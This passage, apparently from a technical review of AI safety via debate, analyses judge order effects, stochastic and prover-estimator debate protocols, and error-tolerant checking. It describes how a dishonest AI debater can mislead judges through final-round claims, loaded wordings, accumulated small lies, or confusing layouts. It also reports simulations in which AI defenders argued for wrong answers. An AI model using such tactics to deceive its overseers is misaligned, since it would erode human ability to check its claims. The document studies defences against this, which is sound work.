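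People's prior beliefs made little difference to their accuracy in one experiment and a large difference in the other. In the COVID-19 debates, people who accepted the consensus ended at 71% accuracy and skeptics at 69%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, people who started with the right general belief about a technology ended at 70%, and those who started with the wrong one ended at 44%. Prior beliefs, like history effects, are not part of the query. The beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the groups in each experiment may have differed in other ways too.

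Neither experiment measures the judges' order effects. Rahman and colleagues had the debaters speak in the same order in every round, and each participant judged almost nine debates on average, so earlier debates may have influenced later verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* used simultaneous statements and swapped their order between debates, which balances an order effect without estimating it. It also had each person judge only one debate, so no debate could influence the next, but developers who employ regular judges need to know how large that influence is. The best estimate of a human order effect in debate is still the first-speaker advantage that Liu and colleagues found with their four detective stories.

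### Experiments with AI judges

Carro and colleagues used an AI judge to compare simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument before replying. Every pair of the four models debated the 145 remaining questions, with each model opening once per question. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the pair's 290 sequential debates.

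The last word may have swayed the judge, or the extra chance to reply may have produced better arguments. The second speaker may also have been left with the position the judge preferred. The opening model chose its position after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own earlier answers. The models often switched sides to suit this description, but the AI that actually judged the debate had no such views. If each model chose the same position when it opened, whichever spoke second had to defend the other one. On average, the judge picked the same position in 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, so defending that position would have been a big advantage.

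AI judges also differed from people, and from each other, in how much debate helped them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested AI judges on the same topics and found that GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less room to improve than people did. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges told to imitate particular people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for an AI judge without a persona.

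A developer therefore cannot test an AI judge and assume that people will behave the same way. Even the direction of an order effect can differ. Liu and colleagues found an advantage for the first speaker with human judges, while Carro and colleagues found an advantage for the second speaker with AI judges.

### Playing both orders

If the tests show an order effect, the simplest remedy is to hold two debates on each question, so that each side opens once. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge then decide who did better overall. This treats the sides equally, but the judge has twice as much to read and may still remember the first debate while reading the second.

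Separate judges can decide the two debates instead. In the earlier example, the honest debater wins 75% of the time when speaking last and 45% when speaking first. The honest debater would then win both debates 34% of the time, lose both 14% of the time, and win only one about 52% of the time. A developer who needs one answer could discard the split decisions, and the remaining answers would be right 71% of the time. But each usable answer would take more than four debates on average.

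Training can also use the split decisions, because the true answer still wins 60% of debates on average. But if the honest side won 60% of debates when speaking last and 30% when speaking first, playing both orders equally often would be fair to the debaters but would still reward lying, because the honest side would win only 45% of debates on average.

A version that takes less work alternates the order within one debate. Alice opens the first round and Bob the second, so each side has the same average position. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* used this method when panels of AI judges discussed a case, reversing the order of their comments in the second round. In a two-round debate, however, Alice would speak both first and last, which makes the imbalance worse if those positions matter most.

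### Simultaneous statements

The debaters can also write at the same time, each seeing only the statements from earlier rounds, so neither side has an extra chance to reply. In the earlier example with two possible statements per side, Alice wins 40% of the time when she speaks first and 70% when she speaks second. If both sides choose at once and play as well as possible, she wins 55%.

To achieve this, Alice has to choose at random, picking her first statement with probability 3/8, and Bob has to choose between his two with equal probability. If either always made the same choice, the other could exploit it. Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous debates may be noisier and harder for the systems to learn, because the best strategy can require this kind of randomness.

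Simultaneous writing removes the debaters' advantage from speaking second but not the judge's order effect, because the judge still reads one statement before the other. The developer therefore also has to randomize the order of the statements on the page. Nobody can answer the statements in the final round, so a dishonest debater can save a false claim for it. A judge who is told to ignore new claims in that round has to recognize which ones are new.

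Michael and colleagues compromised by having the debaters give their opening statements simultaneously and then take turns. The judge saw each pair of speeches only when both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have exposed them.

### Claims fixed in advance

Another way to reduce the advantage of replying is to make debaters commit to their main claims before the debate starts. Irving and colleagues gave an early demonstration in their 2018 digit game. In the four-pixel version, they first counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar, so the liar could adapt to the pixels already shown. The honest side won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when the liar did. When the liar had to name one false digit in advance, the honest side won 83.8% of games when it moved first and 86.7% when the liar did.

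Fixing the lie therefore cut the gap between the two orders from 17.4 points to 2.9. Since this judge never saw the order of the pixels, both gaps came from the game itself. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can ignore the opponent's latest move and copy any plan that would win for the first player. The second player can also respond to that move when doing so is better.

The result suggests fixing debaters' opening claims before measuring order effects in human judges, since this removes much of the difference between speaking orders that the judge doesn't cause. A judge could still give too much weight to the last speech. The rule also hurts honest debaters, who cannot correct a careless opening claim without losing. Debaters may respond by keeping their opening claims vague.

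*Humans Correct Their Judgments* applied a related rule to language models. Each debater had to defend the same general position throughout, for example that nobody has yet printed a human organ. Without the rule, a debater assigned the false side might have drifted toward the truth until it agreed with its opponent in different words.

### A handicap for the favored side

In Go, the player who moves second gets extra points, often 6.5, to make up for the first player's advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest doing the same in debate. In the earlier example, the system learned to deny every claim because the side that said yes always opened and the judge favored the last speaker by 15 percentage points. If a win is worth 1 and the developer adds 0.15 to the opener's reward and subtracts 0.15 from the other side's, a true answer gets an average reward of 0.60 and a false one 0.40, whether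 its side speaks first or last.

This corrects the average reward but not individual verdicts. Correcting those requires the judge to give a score instead of naming a winner, and Irving and colleagues were unsure how to ask for one. The judge could give a probability, as Michael and colleagues' judges did, and the developer could require the favored side to reach, say, 65% instead of 50%. But those judges were overconfident when they felt most certain, so a fixed threshold may correct close debates better than one-sided ones.

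Irving and colleagues add that win-or-lose verdicts can serve as scores if they are noisy enough compared with the advantage. A better argument then wins somewhat more often, which the developer can see in the averages. No handicap can correct for a judge who always sides with the last speaker, because those verdicts contain no information about the arguments.

A handicap requires no extra debates once the developer knows the size of the advantage, but a wrong estimate can be worse than no correction. If the developer applied the 0.15 in the wrong direction, a true yes would earn 0.30 and a false no would earn 0.70. A developer could make this mistake by measuring the advantage on AI judges and applying the result to human judges. The developer also needs to update the handicap regularly if judges change with experience, and a single number cannot correct an effect that favors different speakers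 on different questions.

### One leaf query at a time

The developer can also have someone who has not seen the debate answer only the disputed leaf query. The order of the speeches then cannot affect the answer, and using a new person for each query keeps one case from affecting the next.

Irving and colleagues consider a milder version for long debates, in which the judge sees only a few statements at a time. A judge who cannot follow 100 statements may be able to check any three in a row. In theory this version is just as powerful, since DEBATE = PSPACE still holds. They warn that in practice it feels less natural, and that people may make more mistakes when they see so little.

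Some evidence from AI judges suggests that showing a judge less of the debate does not necessarily make it less accurate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems and logic puzzles, another criticized the solutions, and a weaker AI judge decided whether each solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic made the judge significantly more accurate. Removing the later rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the first criticism, made no measurable difference.

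The critic didn't help in the other two combinations. Those judges checked the solutions much less often when a critic was present and treated the criticism as testimony instead of verifying it. A bare leaf query might avoid this problem by giving the judge no opinion to rely on, although Elasky and colleagues did not test that. Their tasks were also self-contained. A judge can work through a program in their head without knowing why anyone disputed it, but can't decide whether a study's sample is large enough without knowing what the study was trying to measure.

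The leaf query must therefore include the background the judge needs, and somebody has to choose it. If the debaters choose it, removing the debate makes their wording matter more, because the judge has nothing else to rely on. Somebody also has to check that the answer to the leaf query settles the original dispute.

### A panel of 101 judges

Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. Whether this helps depends on the speaking order the judges see. Suppose 101 judges vote independently, and the honest debater again wins 75% of verdicts when speaking last and 45% when speaking first. If every judge reads the version in which the honest debater speaks first, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, compared with 45% for a single judge.

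Now suppose that 50 judges read one order and 51 read the other. Their average accuracy is about 60%, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. The developer can split the panel this way without knowing which debater is honest or which position the judges favor.

| How 101 judges read the debate | Accuracy of each judge | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All with the honest debater first | 45% | 16% |
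| Split between the two orders | 75% or 45% | 98% |
| Split, with a wording that costs 20 points | 55% or 25% | 1% |

The 98% figure assumes that judges have these chances of being right on this particular debate, not just an average of 60% over many debates. If all the judges were right on the same 60% of debates and wrong on the rest, the majority would be right only 60% of the time, however large the panel.

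Real panels have been much smaller. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* combined the votes of groups of three people who had read the same debate, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate made them more confident but no more accurate. When the judges were copies of one AI model, the majority was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

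The last row of the table shows why splitting the panel fails when a debater writes the wording. There are only two speaking orders, so the developer can assign each to half the judges, and a bias toward the last speaker then helps each side equally. But there are countless ways to word a query, and a dishonest debater can choose one that misleads judges in both orders. If that wording lowers every judge's accuracy by 20 points, the majority is almost always wrong. A drop of more than about 10 points puts average accuracy below one half, and adding judges then makes a wrong majority more likely.

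Letting each side write a version for half the panel does not restore the balance. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with the honest debater's wording and 20% with the dishonest debater's. The average is 45%, and the majority is right about one time in eight. Swapping the order reverses the same bias, but the honest debater's wording may help less than the dishonest debater's wording hurts. Fixing a plain wording in advance, as in the contract example, works only for questions the developer foresaw, and that wording may have its own framing effect.

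## Random verdicts: repeated questions and the limit on how much they may matter

A developer can also accept that verdicts vary and have the debaters argue about how often judges would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of doubly-efficient debate that works this way. They model the human judge as an oracle that answers each query by asking a randomly chosen person. If three in four people would say that a caffeine study has a clear flaw, the oracle returns yes with probability 75%, and an honest debater has to know that figure rather than guess what one person will say.

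### One step of the debate

Alice claims that the plan M says yes with probability at least two-thirds, and Bob disputes it. They go through M step by step. When M needs a human verdict, such as whether a caffeine study has a clear methodological flaw, four things happen:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 75%.
2. The two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1, using separate copies so that neither can adjust its number to the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
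3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer at this step is yes. Since 0.43 is below 0.75, the debate treats the study as flawed and M leaves it out.
4. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it, claiming that Alice's probability is wrong.

If Bob never stops the debate, the result is M's output at the last step, and no people are consulted. If he does stop it, the verifier puts the query where he stopped to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and Bob wins otherwise. Bob can therefore make only one challenge.

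The shared random draw stops Alice from picking the answers she likes. If she could just report that a person called the study sound, Bob could not prove her wrong, because one person in four would say so. The sum in the second step is uniformly random if at least one of the two numbers is, so one honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized the main theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the code that Irving (2023) shared with other Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Bob accepts or rejects Alice's probability before the draw, which uses randomness from outside the debate. In the paper's slightly different version, Bob sees the draw first.

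### Small lies at every step

Bob can win a challenge only if Alice's figure is wrong by more than the verifier's tolerance, so Alice can misstate every figure by slightly less than that.

The contract with 1,000 clauses shows how much Alice could gain. Suppose the judge passes each clause with probability 99.85%, and the contract counts as harmless only if every clause passes. The chance that every clause passes is 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%, so the correct answer is no. Alice says 100% for every clause. Each of her figures is off by 0.15 percentage points, which is within a tolerance of 1/600 (about 0.17 points), so Bob can't win a challenge against any of them. Together, her figures imply that the contract is certain to pass.

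In general, errors of about 1/T at each of T steps can add up to a large change in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if some other oracle O′ replaces the oracle O, then for every input x

$$\left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \sup_z \left|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|$$

The right-hand side is K times the largest difference between the two oracles on any query z. If no answer probability changes by more than one percentage point, M's probability of outputting yes changes by less than K percentage points.

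In the published version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with a survey of n people. The average answer hardly moves if a few people misreport, so K can be close to 1. But suppose M computes whether the number of yes answers is odd. With 1,000 people who each misreport 0.1% of the time, M gets this right only about 57% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for a result this fragile is almost meaningless, because a single error can reverse it.

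K also depends on the judges. If M takes the majority of 1,000 independent verdicts and people split evenly on every query, a small shift can change the result, and K is about 25. If 75% of people say yes to every query, K is only about 3.5. A developer therefore cannot work out K from the plan without knowing something about the people who will answer.

### What the theorem promises and costs

The theorem applies to any question that M decides with a clear margin, saying yes with probability above two-thirds when the answer is yes and below one-third when it is no. If M takes T steps, is K-Lipschitz and uses queries of length l, there is a debate with these costs, up to constant factors:

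| Resource | Cost |
|---|---|
| Time for an honest debater | K²T log T |
| Time for the verifier | K² + l log T |
| Human verdicts, if Bob stops the debate | K² |

An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the correct answer is yes, and an honest Bob limits her chance of winning to at most 2/5 when it is no. If K is fixed, the number of human verdicts does not grow with T, as in the simplest protocol. The debate saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. For the contract, K is about 1,000, as large as the number of clauses, so asking about every clause would take less human effort.

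The constant factors are large. The proof sets d to 150K, rounded up. The verifier then allows Alice an error of 1/(4d) and collects 192d² log 100 verdicts, with a natural logarithm:

| K | d | Tolerance, in percentage points | Verdicts on the disputed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.17 | 20 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.017 | 2 billion |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 0.00017 | 20 trillion |

These figures are not recommendations, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose them to make the proof simple. They tell readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the Lean version, which are different. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to that version, says that the Lean version proves correctness but counts only oracle queries as time. The Lean version also uses a slightly different definition of K-Lipschitz, which makes the theorem a little stronger.

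Better statistics alone would not make the debate practical. For K = 1, the proof requires the sample average to be within 1/1,200 of the true rate 98% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that 3.3 million verdicts are enough. If the true rate is 75%, even an ideal calculation would still require about 1.5 million verdicts.

Loosening the tolerance helps far more. Irving told a Lean user that the thresholds are probabilities of success and need only exceed one half. Reworking the published proof with d = 10K shows that an honest Alice still wins at least 54.4% of the time when the answer is yes, and a dishonest one wins at most 49.3% of the time when it is no. For K = 1, the tolerance is then 2.5 percentage points and the verifier needs about 88,000 verdicts. However, the training signal is much weaker, because honesty now does only slightly better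 than lying.

The debaters also need to predict the judges' answers very accurately. With the published constants and K = 1, an honest Alice has to predict the share of people who would say yes to within about 0.08 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that it may be too much to assume AI systems can do this, and they ask whether an approximate model of human judgment would be enough.

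Wrong verdicts also cause problems for debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct learning problems in which the best learner makes only m mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to m times k. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, and its error rate can settle near the rate of wrong labels. In debate, the error rate may stay several times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts. This is a worst-case result that lets an adversary choose which verdicts are wrong, so random mistakes by the judge could do less damage.

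### The same question in another context

The theorem assumes one fixed probability of yes for each query, but its definitions also show what happens if a change of context shifts those probabilities. Suppose people call studies flawed more often in the afternoon than in the morning, and no answer probability differs by more than δ between the two. By the definition of K-Lipschitz, M's chance of saying yes then differs by less than Kδ. If M says yes with probability above two-thirds in the morning, it will still say yes more than half the time in the afternoon as long as

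$$K\delta \le \tfrac{1}{6}$$

because 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. For K = 1, every answer probability can shift by 16.7 percentage points without changing the majority answer. For K = 10 the limit is 1.7 points, and for the contract it is 0.017. The margin may still shrink. If M's chance of yes falls to 55%, yes remains the majority answer, but the theorem no longer covers the question because it requires two-thirds.

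The debate is far more fragile than M's majority answer, because with the published constants the verifier's tolerance is 1/(600K), a hundredth of the shift that the majority answer can withstand. Suppose K = 1 and Alice correctly predicts that, in the morning, 75% of people would call the study flawed. Bob stops the debate, and the verifier collects its 20 million verdicts in the afternoon, when the rate is 75.2%. More than 99.9% of the time, the sample average will fall outside the tolerance and Alice will lose. The same shift at every query would change M's chance of saying yes by less than 0.2 percentage points.

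A shift in context can also let a dishonest debater win. Suppose 75% of people usually agree, but Alice falsely says 80%. Bob, who is honest and relies on the usual rate, stops the debate. If the verifier happens to ask in a context where 80% of people agree, Bob loses.

If the verifier always asks in the same context, the debaters can learn the rates for that context, and the theorem applies to M with verdicts from that context. But an honest Alice can lose if the context changes from one batch of verdicts to the next. For example, if the rate is 70% in half the batches and 80% in the other half, and the tolerance is 2.5 points, no prediction is close enough to both, so she loses at least half her challenges. If the developer instead picks a context at random for each verdict, every batch averages about 75%, and Alice can safely predict that. The developer should therefore spread the verdicts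 on a query over many people, times and sets of earlier cases, much as a panel can divide its members between speaking orders.

### Why more verdicts do not remove a framing effect

As with voting in amplification, more verdicts reduce chance error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of verdicts, but they don't remove the effect of a framing they all share. Any gap between the rate Alice predicted and the rate in the verifier's context stays the same.

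Suppose Alice predicts 75%, which is right for the plain wording, and the tolerance is 2.5 points. The table compares her chance of surviving a challenge when the verifier uses the plain wording and when it uses a loaded wording that raises the rate to 80%:

| Verdicts collected | Plain wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

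More verdicts protect an honest Alice under the plain wording, but under the loaded wording they make her defeat more certain, because she can no longer win by luck. UK AISI draws the same distinction for M, which can overcome noise with enough samples but needs different questions to avoid a systematic error.

Even a weak shared influence can make most of the verdicts redundant. The formula for correlated votes in amplification implies that 20 million verdicts with an average correlation of 0.0001 carry as much information as about 10,000 independent ones. Their average then typically misses the long-run rate by about 0.4 percentage points. With the published tolerance of 0.17 points, Alice would lose about 70% of challenges even if she predicted that rate perfectly.

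Real framing effects are large enough to matter. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalyzed 44,900 human ratings of whether 3,000 tweets contained offensive language or hate speech. People had labeled the same tweets using five versions of the task. The share they labeled offensive or hateful varied between versions with a standard deviation of 2.7 to 3.3 percentage points. That is 16 to 20 times the published tolerance for K = 1, and slightly more than the looser tolerance of 2.5 points. These are averages over all the tweets, so shifts on individual tweets could be larger.

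Reiter and colleagues also had seven AI models label the tweets three times under each of twelve task designs. The margin of error for the share of offensive tweets was 1.5 points when it included only the sampling of tweets, 1.6 when it also included differences between repeated runs, and 11.1 when it included differences between task designs as well. A developer who tested a stand-in for the human judges only by repeating one design would have missed almost all of this uncertainty.

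### A guarantee based on how often people check wrongly

In the stochastic debate, the verdicts define the correct answer, so a person who gives an unusual verdict has not made a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead covers claims that are true or false whatever the reviewer thinks. One AI system defends the claim, with no second debater, and a person who may make mistakes runs a series of small checks on the claim.

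Their main example is a conference schedule that the AI says has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that one speaker's two sessions do not overlap, and checks requirements picked at random against the records. Two numbers describe each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If one of 100 requirements fails, q is 99%.
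- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

In the worst case, a check that the person gets wrong always passes. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

The organizer keeps a score that starts at 1, divides it by q̄ after each passed check, and rejects the claim if any check fails. To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, the organizer accepts only when the score reaches 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds however the AI adapts its answers. They also prove that, if the score can reach the threshold in the time available, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the probability that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round.

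For checks that catch a false claim half the time when done correctly, and an AI that always answers adequately, the formulas give:

| Chance of checking correctly, at least | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 40% | 14 | Practically zero |

Careless checking therefore harms true claims more than it weakens the protection against false ones. The organizer can make up for weak evidence by asking for more passes, but each extra check is another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake.

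Smaller checks help if people do them more reliably. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with assumed error rates, a person checks a claimed product of two matrices either by multiplying them by hand or by running five quick random tests. The person completes the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so a false product could pass up to 6.2% of the time. The five tests lower that limit to 3.3% and still accept a true product at least 91.1% of the time.

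The schedule is a case where the method is impractical. With 100 requirements and a person who checks correctly 90% of the time, the organizer needs more than 300 passes, because each random check is unlikely to hit the one conflict. Reading the whole list twice would take 200 checks and would miss the conflict only about 1% of the time, provided the organizer's chance of error on the second reading were still 10%.

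### What independence the guarantee needs

The rounds do not have to be independent, so the approach suits a context-sensitive judge. A reviewer may get tired, or check less carefully after a string of passes. The guarantee still holds if c is low enough to cover the reviewer's worst state, and the organizer can use a lower c in later rounds if all the values are set in advance.

But c has to hold after every possible history and for every answer the AI might give. Suppose a reviewer checks records correctly 99% of the time in most layouts but only 40% of the time in one confusing layout. If that layout is rare in testing, the reviewer's average may be 98%. A dishonest AI can use the confusing layout every time, so c is 40%. As Zhang and colleagues warn, an average success rate is therefore no evidence for the bound, even if every statement the AI makes is accurate.

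The proof also requires that, within a round, whether the person carries out the check correctly is independent of the check's random outcome, given everything that happened before the check. In the matrix example, the person multiplies by random numbers, and only some draws expose a wrong product. If those draws also involved the hardest arithmetic, the person might miss the error far more often than the formula allows.

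Nobody has yet measured these bounds for people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with AI models as both defender and reviewer, but the reviewer didn't use the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. When they told the defender to argue for wrong answers to difficult science questions, the reviewer accepted 6% of those answers. It accepted 9% when they also told the defender that the reviewer was a smaller model and instructed the defender to keep up a convincing defense.

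The approach also does not cover contested judgments, because it needs a claim that is definitely true or false. In the caffeine plan, a person could use it to check that every included study lasted at least six weeks. But whether a study has a "clear" flaw may have no answer apart from what people say, and then there is no error rate to measure.

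## Arguments built to survive some wrong verdicts

Suppose a claim about caffeine and learning counts as true if most of 90 published studies support it, and 60 of them do. The judge would have to wrongly reject at least 15 of those 60 to change the result, since 45 is not a majority of 90. In the contract with 1,000 clauses, one wrong rejection was enough to change the result. Several protocols from 2025 and 2026 build on this difference, and their guarantees for true claims cover only arguments that still hold after some wrong verdicts.

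### How easily errors overturn a claim

If the judge gets each of the 60 supporting studies wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong verdicts is at most 60ε, so the chance of 15 or more is at most 60ε/15, or 4ε. A decomposition has *stability* ρ if error rates of at most ε in the subclaims can never cause an error rate above ρε in the parent claim. In this example ρ is 4. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

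The contract has ρ = 1,000. If a different clause goes wrong on each occasion, an error rate of ε per clause can give the whole contract an error rate of 1,000ε. Any claim that depends on all n of its subclaims has ρ = n.

The limit of 4ε allows for errors that cluster. A judge might, 8% of the time, be in a bad mood and reject a random quarter of the supporting studies. That judge would misjudge each study 2% of the time and the overall claim 8% of the time, which is exactly the limit. If the 2% errors were independent, 15 of them would coincide about once in a trillion attempts. The limit for clustered errors is the relevant one for a context-sensitive judge, because the judge's moods and habits can affect many verdicts at once.

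ρ depends on the answers as well as on the rule for combining them. If only 46 of the 90 studies supported the claim, a single error could overturn it, and ρ would be 46.

Li and colleagues use an exact definition from complexity theory, where ρ is called *fractional block sensitivity*. Give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Call a set B of subclaims decisive if reversing all the answers in B would overturn the result. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that gives every decisive set a weight of at least 1:

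$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every decisive set } B$$

In the example, each of the 60 supporting studies has a weight of 1/15 and the other 30 have zero, so the total, ρ, is 4. If the claim also required a trial registry to confirm one fact, that fact would have a weight of 1, because getting it wrong is decisive on its own, and ρ would be 5. The K-Lipschitz condition places a similar limit on a whole plan, while ρ applies to each split.

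Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn and see how much the conclusion changes.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a defense against obfuscated arguments, and corrected its definition of stability and its main theorem in July 2026. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

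1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small payment if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, and the protocol draws an answer to each before he moves on to the next. The drawn answers together imply an answer to the parent claim.
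4. If this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she wins the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for it.
6. At the bottom, the judge's verdict replaces the drawn answer.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so they are highest for the judge's verdict at the end. With ρ = 4 and one split, the stakes are 1/16 for the opening answer, 1/4 for the split and 1 for the verdict.

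Suppose the claim about the 90 studies is true, but Bob gives it only a 20% chance. This lowers Alice's average opening payment from 1/16 to 1/80, a loss of 0.05. She says that 20% is too low. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the studies, the drawn answers show a majority, and Alice wins 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.20. If he instead stays consistent with his 20%, the drawn answers must fail to show a majority 80% of the time. Since ρ is 4, his probability for at least one study must then be wrong by 20 percentage points. Alice picks that study, the judge contradicts Bob, and she again wins 0.20 on average. Either way, Bob loses more than the 0.05 he saved, so lying does not help him.

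Without stability, it does. Suppose the contract is harmless and the stakes are the same. Bob says the contract has no chance of being harmless, then gives each of its 1,000 clauses a 99.9% chance of passing, arranged so that exactly one clause fails in every draw. His estimates are consistent, and each clause estimate is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points. Alice loses her opening payment of 0.0625 and wins back about 0.001. Setting the stakes for ρ = 1,000 would protect her, but then the opening payment for a true answer would be one-millionth of the largest stake.

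The 2026 correction matters for this kind of trick because the original definition left out clustered errors like Bob's. It covered only errors that stay small whatever the earlier answers were. The revised definition limits the overall error on each subclaim and allows any pattern of errors across subclaims.

Only completeness needs stability, because a dishonest Alice cannot benefit from making an unstable argument. If one of her q subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. His probability for whichever subclaim she picks is probably wrong by only 1/q, so she wins very little.

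The proof extends this to any strategy for Alice. It fixes her strategy and starts Bob with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's drawn answers from the true ones, the proof adjusts his probabilities to defeat that test. A standard result on gradient descent limits the number of adjustments. Alice can then earn little more than the opening payment, which on average is proportional to how often she answers correctly.

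Nobody can build Bob this way, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, so training still has to find him. Bob's size may also grow exponentially with the number of subclaims per split. Ninety studies have about 10²⁷ possible combinations of answers, so the theorem is useful only for splits into a few parts.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice.

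### Checking one subclaim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems that removes both of these limitations:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim and answers every subclaim. If her answers don't imply her answer to the claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ from her answers. If it exceeds an agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with chances proportional to the weights tᵢ, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
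5. After d splits, the judge answers the leaf query. Alice wins if the verdict matches her answer.

Suppose only 45 of the 90 studies support the claim, but Alice says that 60 do. At least 15 of her 60 yes answers are then false. If Bob picks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one, even if he cannot tell which they are. If Alice instead said that 46 studies support the claim, only one yes answer would have to be false and her lie would be harder to find, but ρ would then be 46 and she would lose at step 3.

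The general proof is almost as short. If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn her result, so her wrong answers form a decisive set. That set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, which gives Bob a chance of at least 1/ρ of picking a wrong answer. Alice then has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits,

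$$\Pr(\text{a lying Alice loses}) \ge \frac{1}{\rho^d}$$

With ρ = 4 and three splits, this guarantees only that a liar loses 1 run in 64, so the developer has to repeat the debate. After 300 runs, there is about a 99% chance that a liar has lost at least once. Reading the whole tree would take 90³, or 729,000, leaf queries.

An honest Alice wins every run if she can find a stable decomposition and answer all the subclaims she lists. For every individual question, honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other side does.

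Under this restriction, an honest debater cannot defend a true claim that has no stable argument. With a limit of 4, for example, an honest Alice cannot defend the true claim that all 1,000 clauses are harmless unless she finds another way to argue for it. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people should distrust an argument that needs fuzzy human judgment at every step and fails if any one judgment is wrong.

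### A limit on what any protocol can save

A three-level tree shows why Li and colleagues' lower bound holds for any protocol that can only query the judge. Each true claim in the tree has 90 subclaims, 60 of them true, so Bob could reach 60³, or 216,000, leaf queries by following true subclaims. Choosing 15 of the 60 at each split picks out 15³, or 3,375, of these queries. Reversing the judge's verdicts on those 3,375 changes the answer at the top from yes to no.

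If someone chooses the 15 reversed leaf queries at random each time, each leaf query has a 1 in 64 chance of being reversed. A checker who asks m leaf queries therefore finds a reversed one with probability at most m/64. A checker who finds none has seen the same answers the original judge would give, so the checker reaches the same conclusion for both judges and is wrong about one of them. To be right at least 90% of the time with either judge, the checker needs at least 52 queries.

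The general proof works the same way. It uses a standard duality theorem to show that the decisive sets can always be spread out this evenly. For an error rate of e, the checker needs at least

$$m \ge (1 - 2e)\,\rho^d$$

queries, even if it sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help and chooses each query after seeing the previous verdicts. The proof assumes that no two leaf queries are the same.

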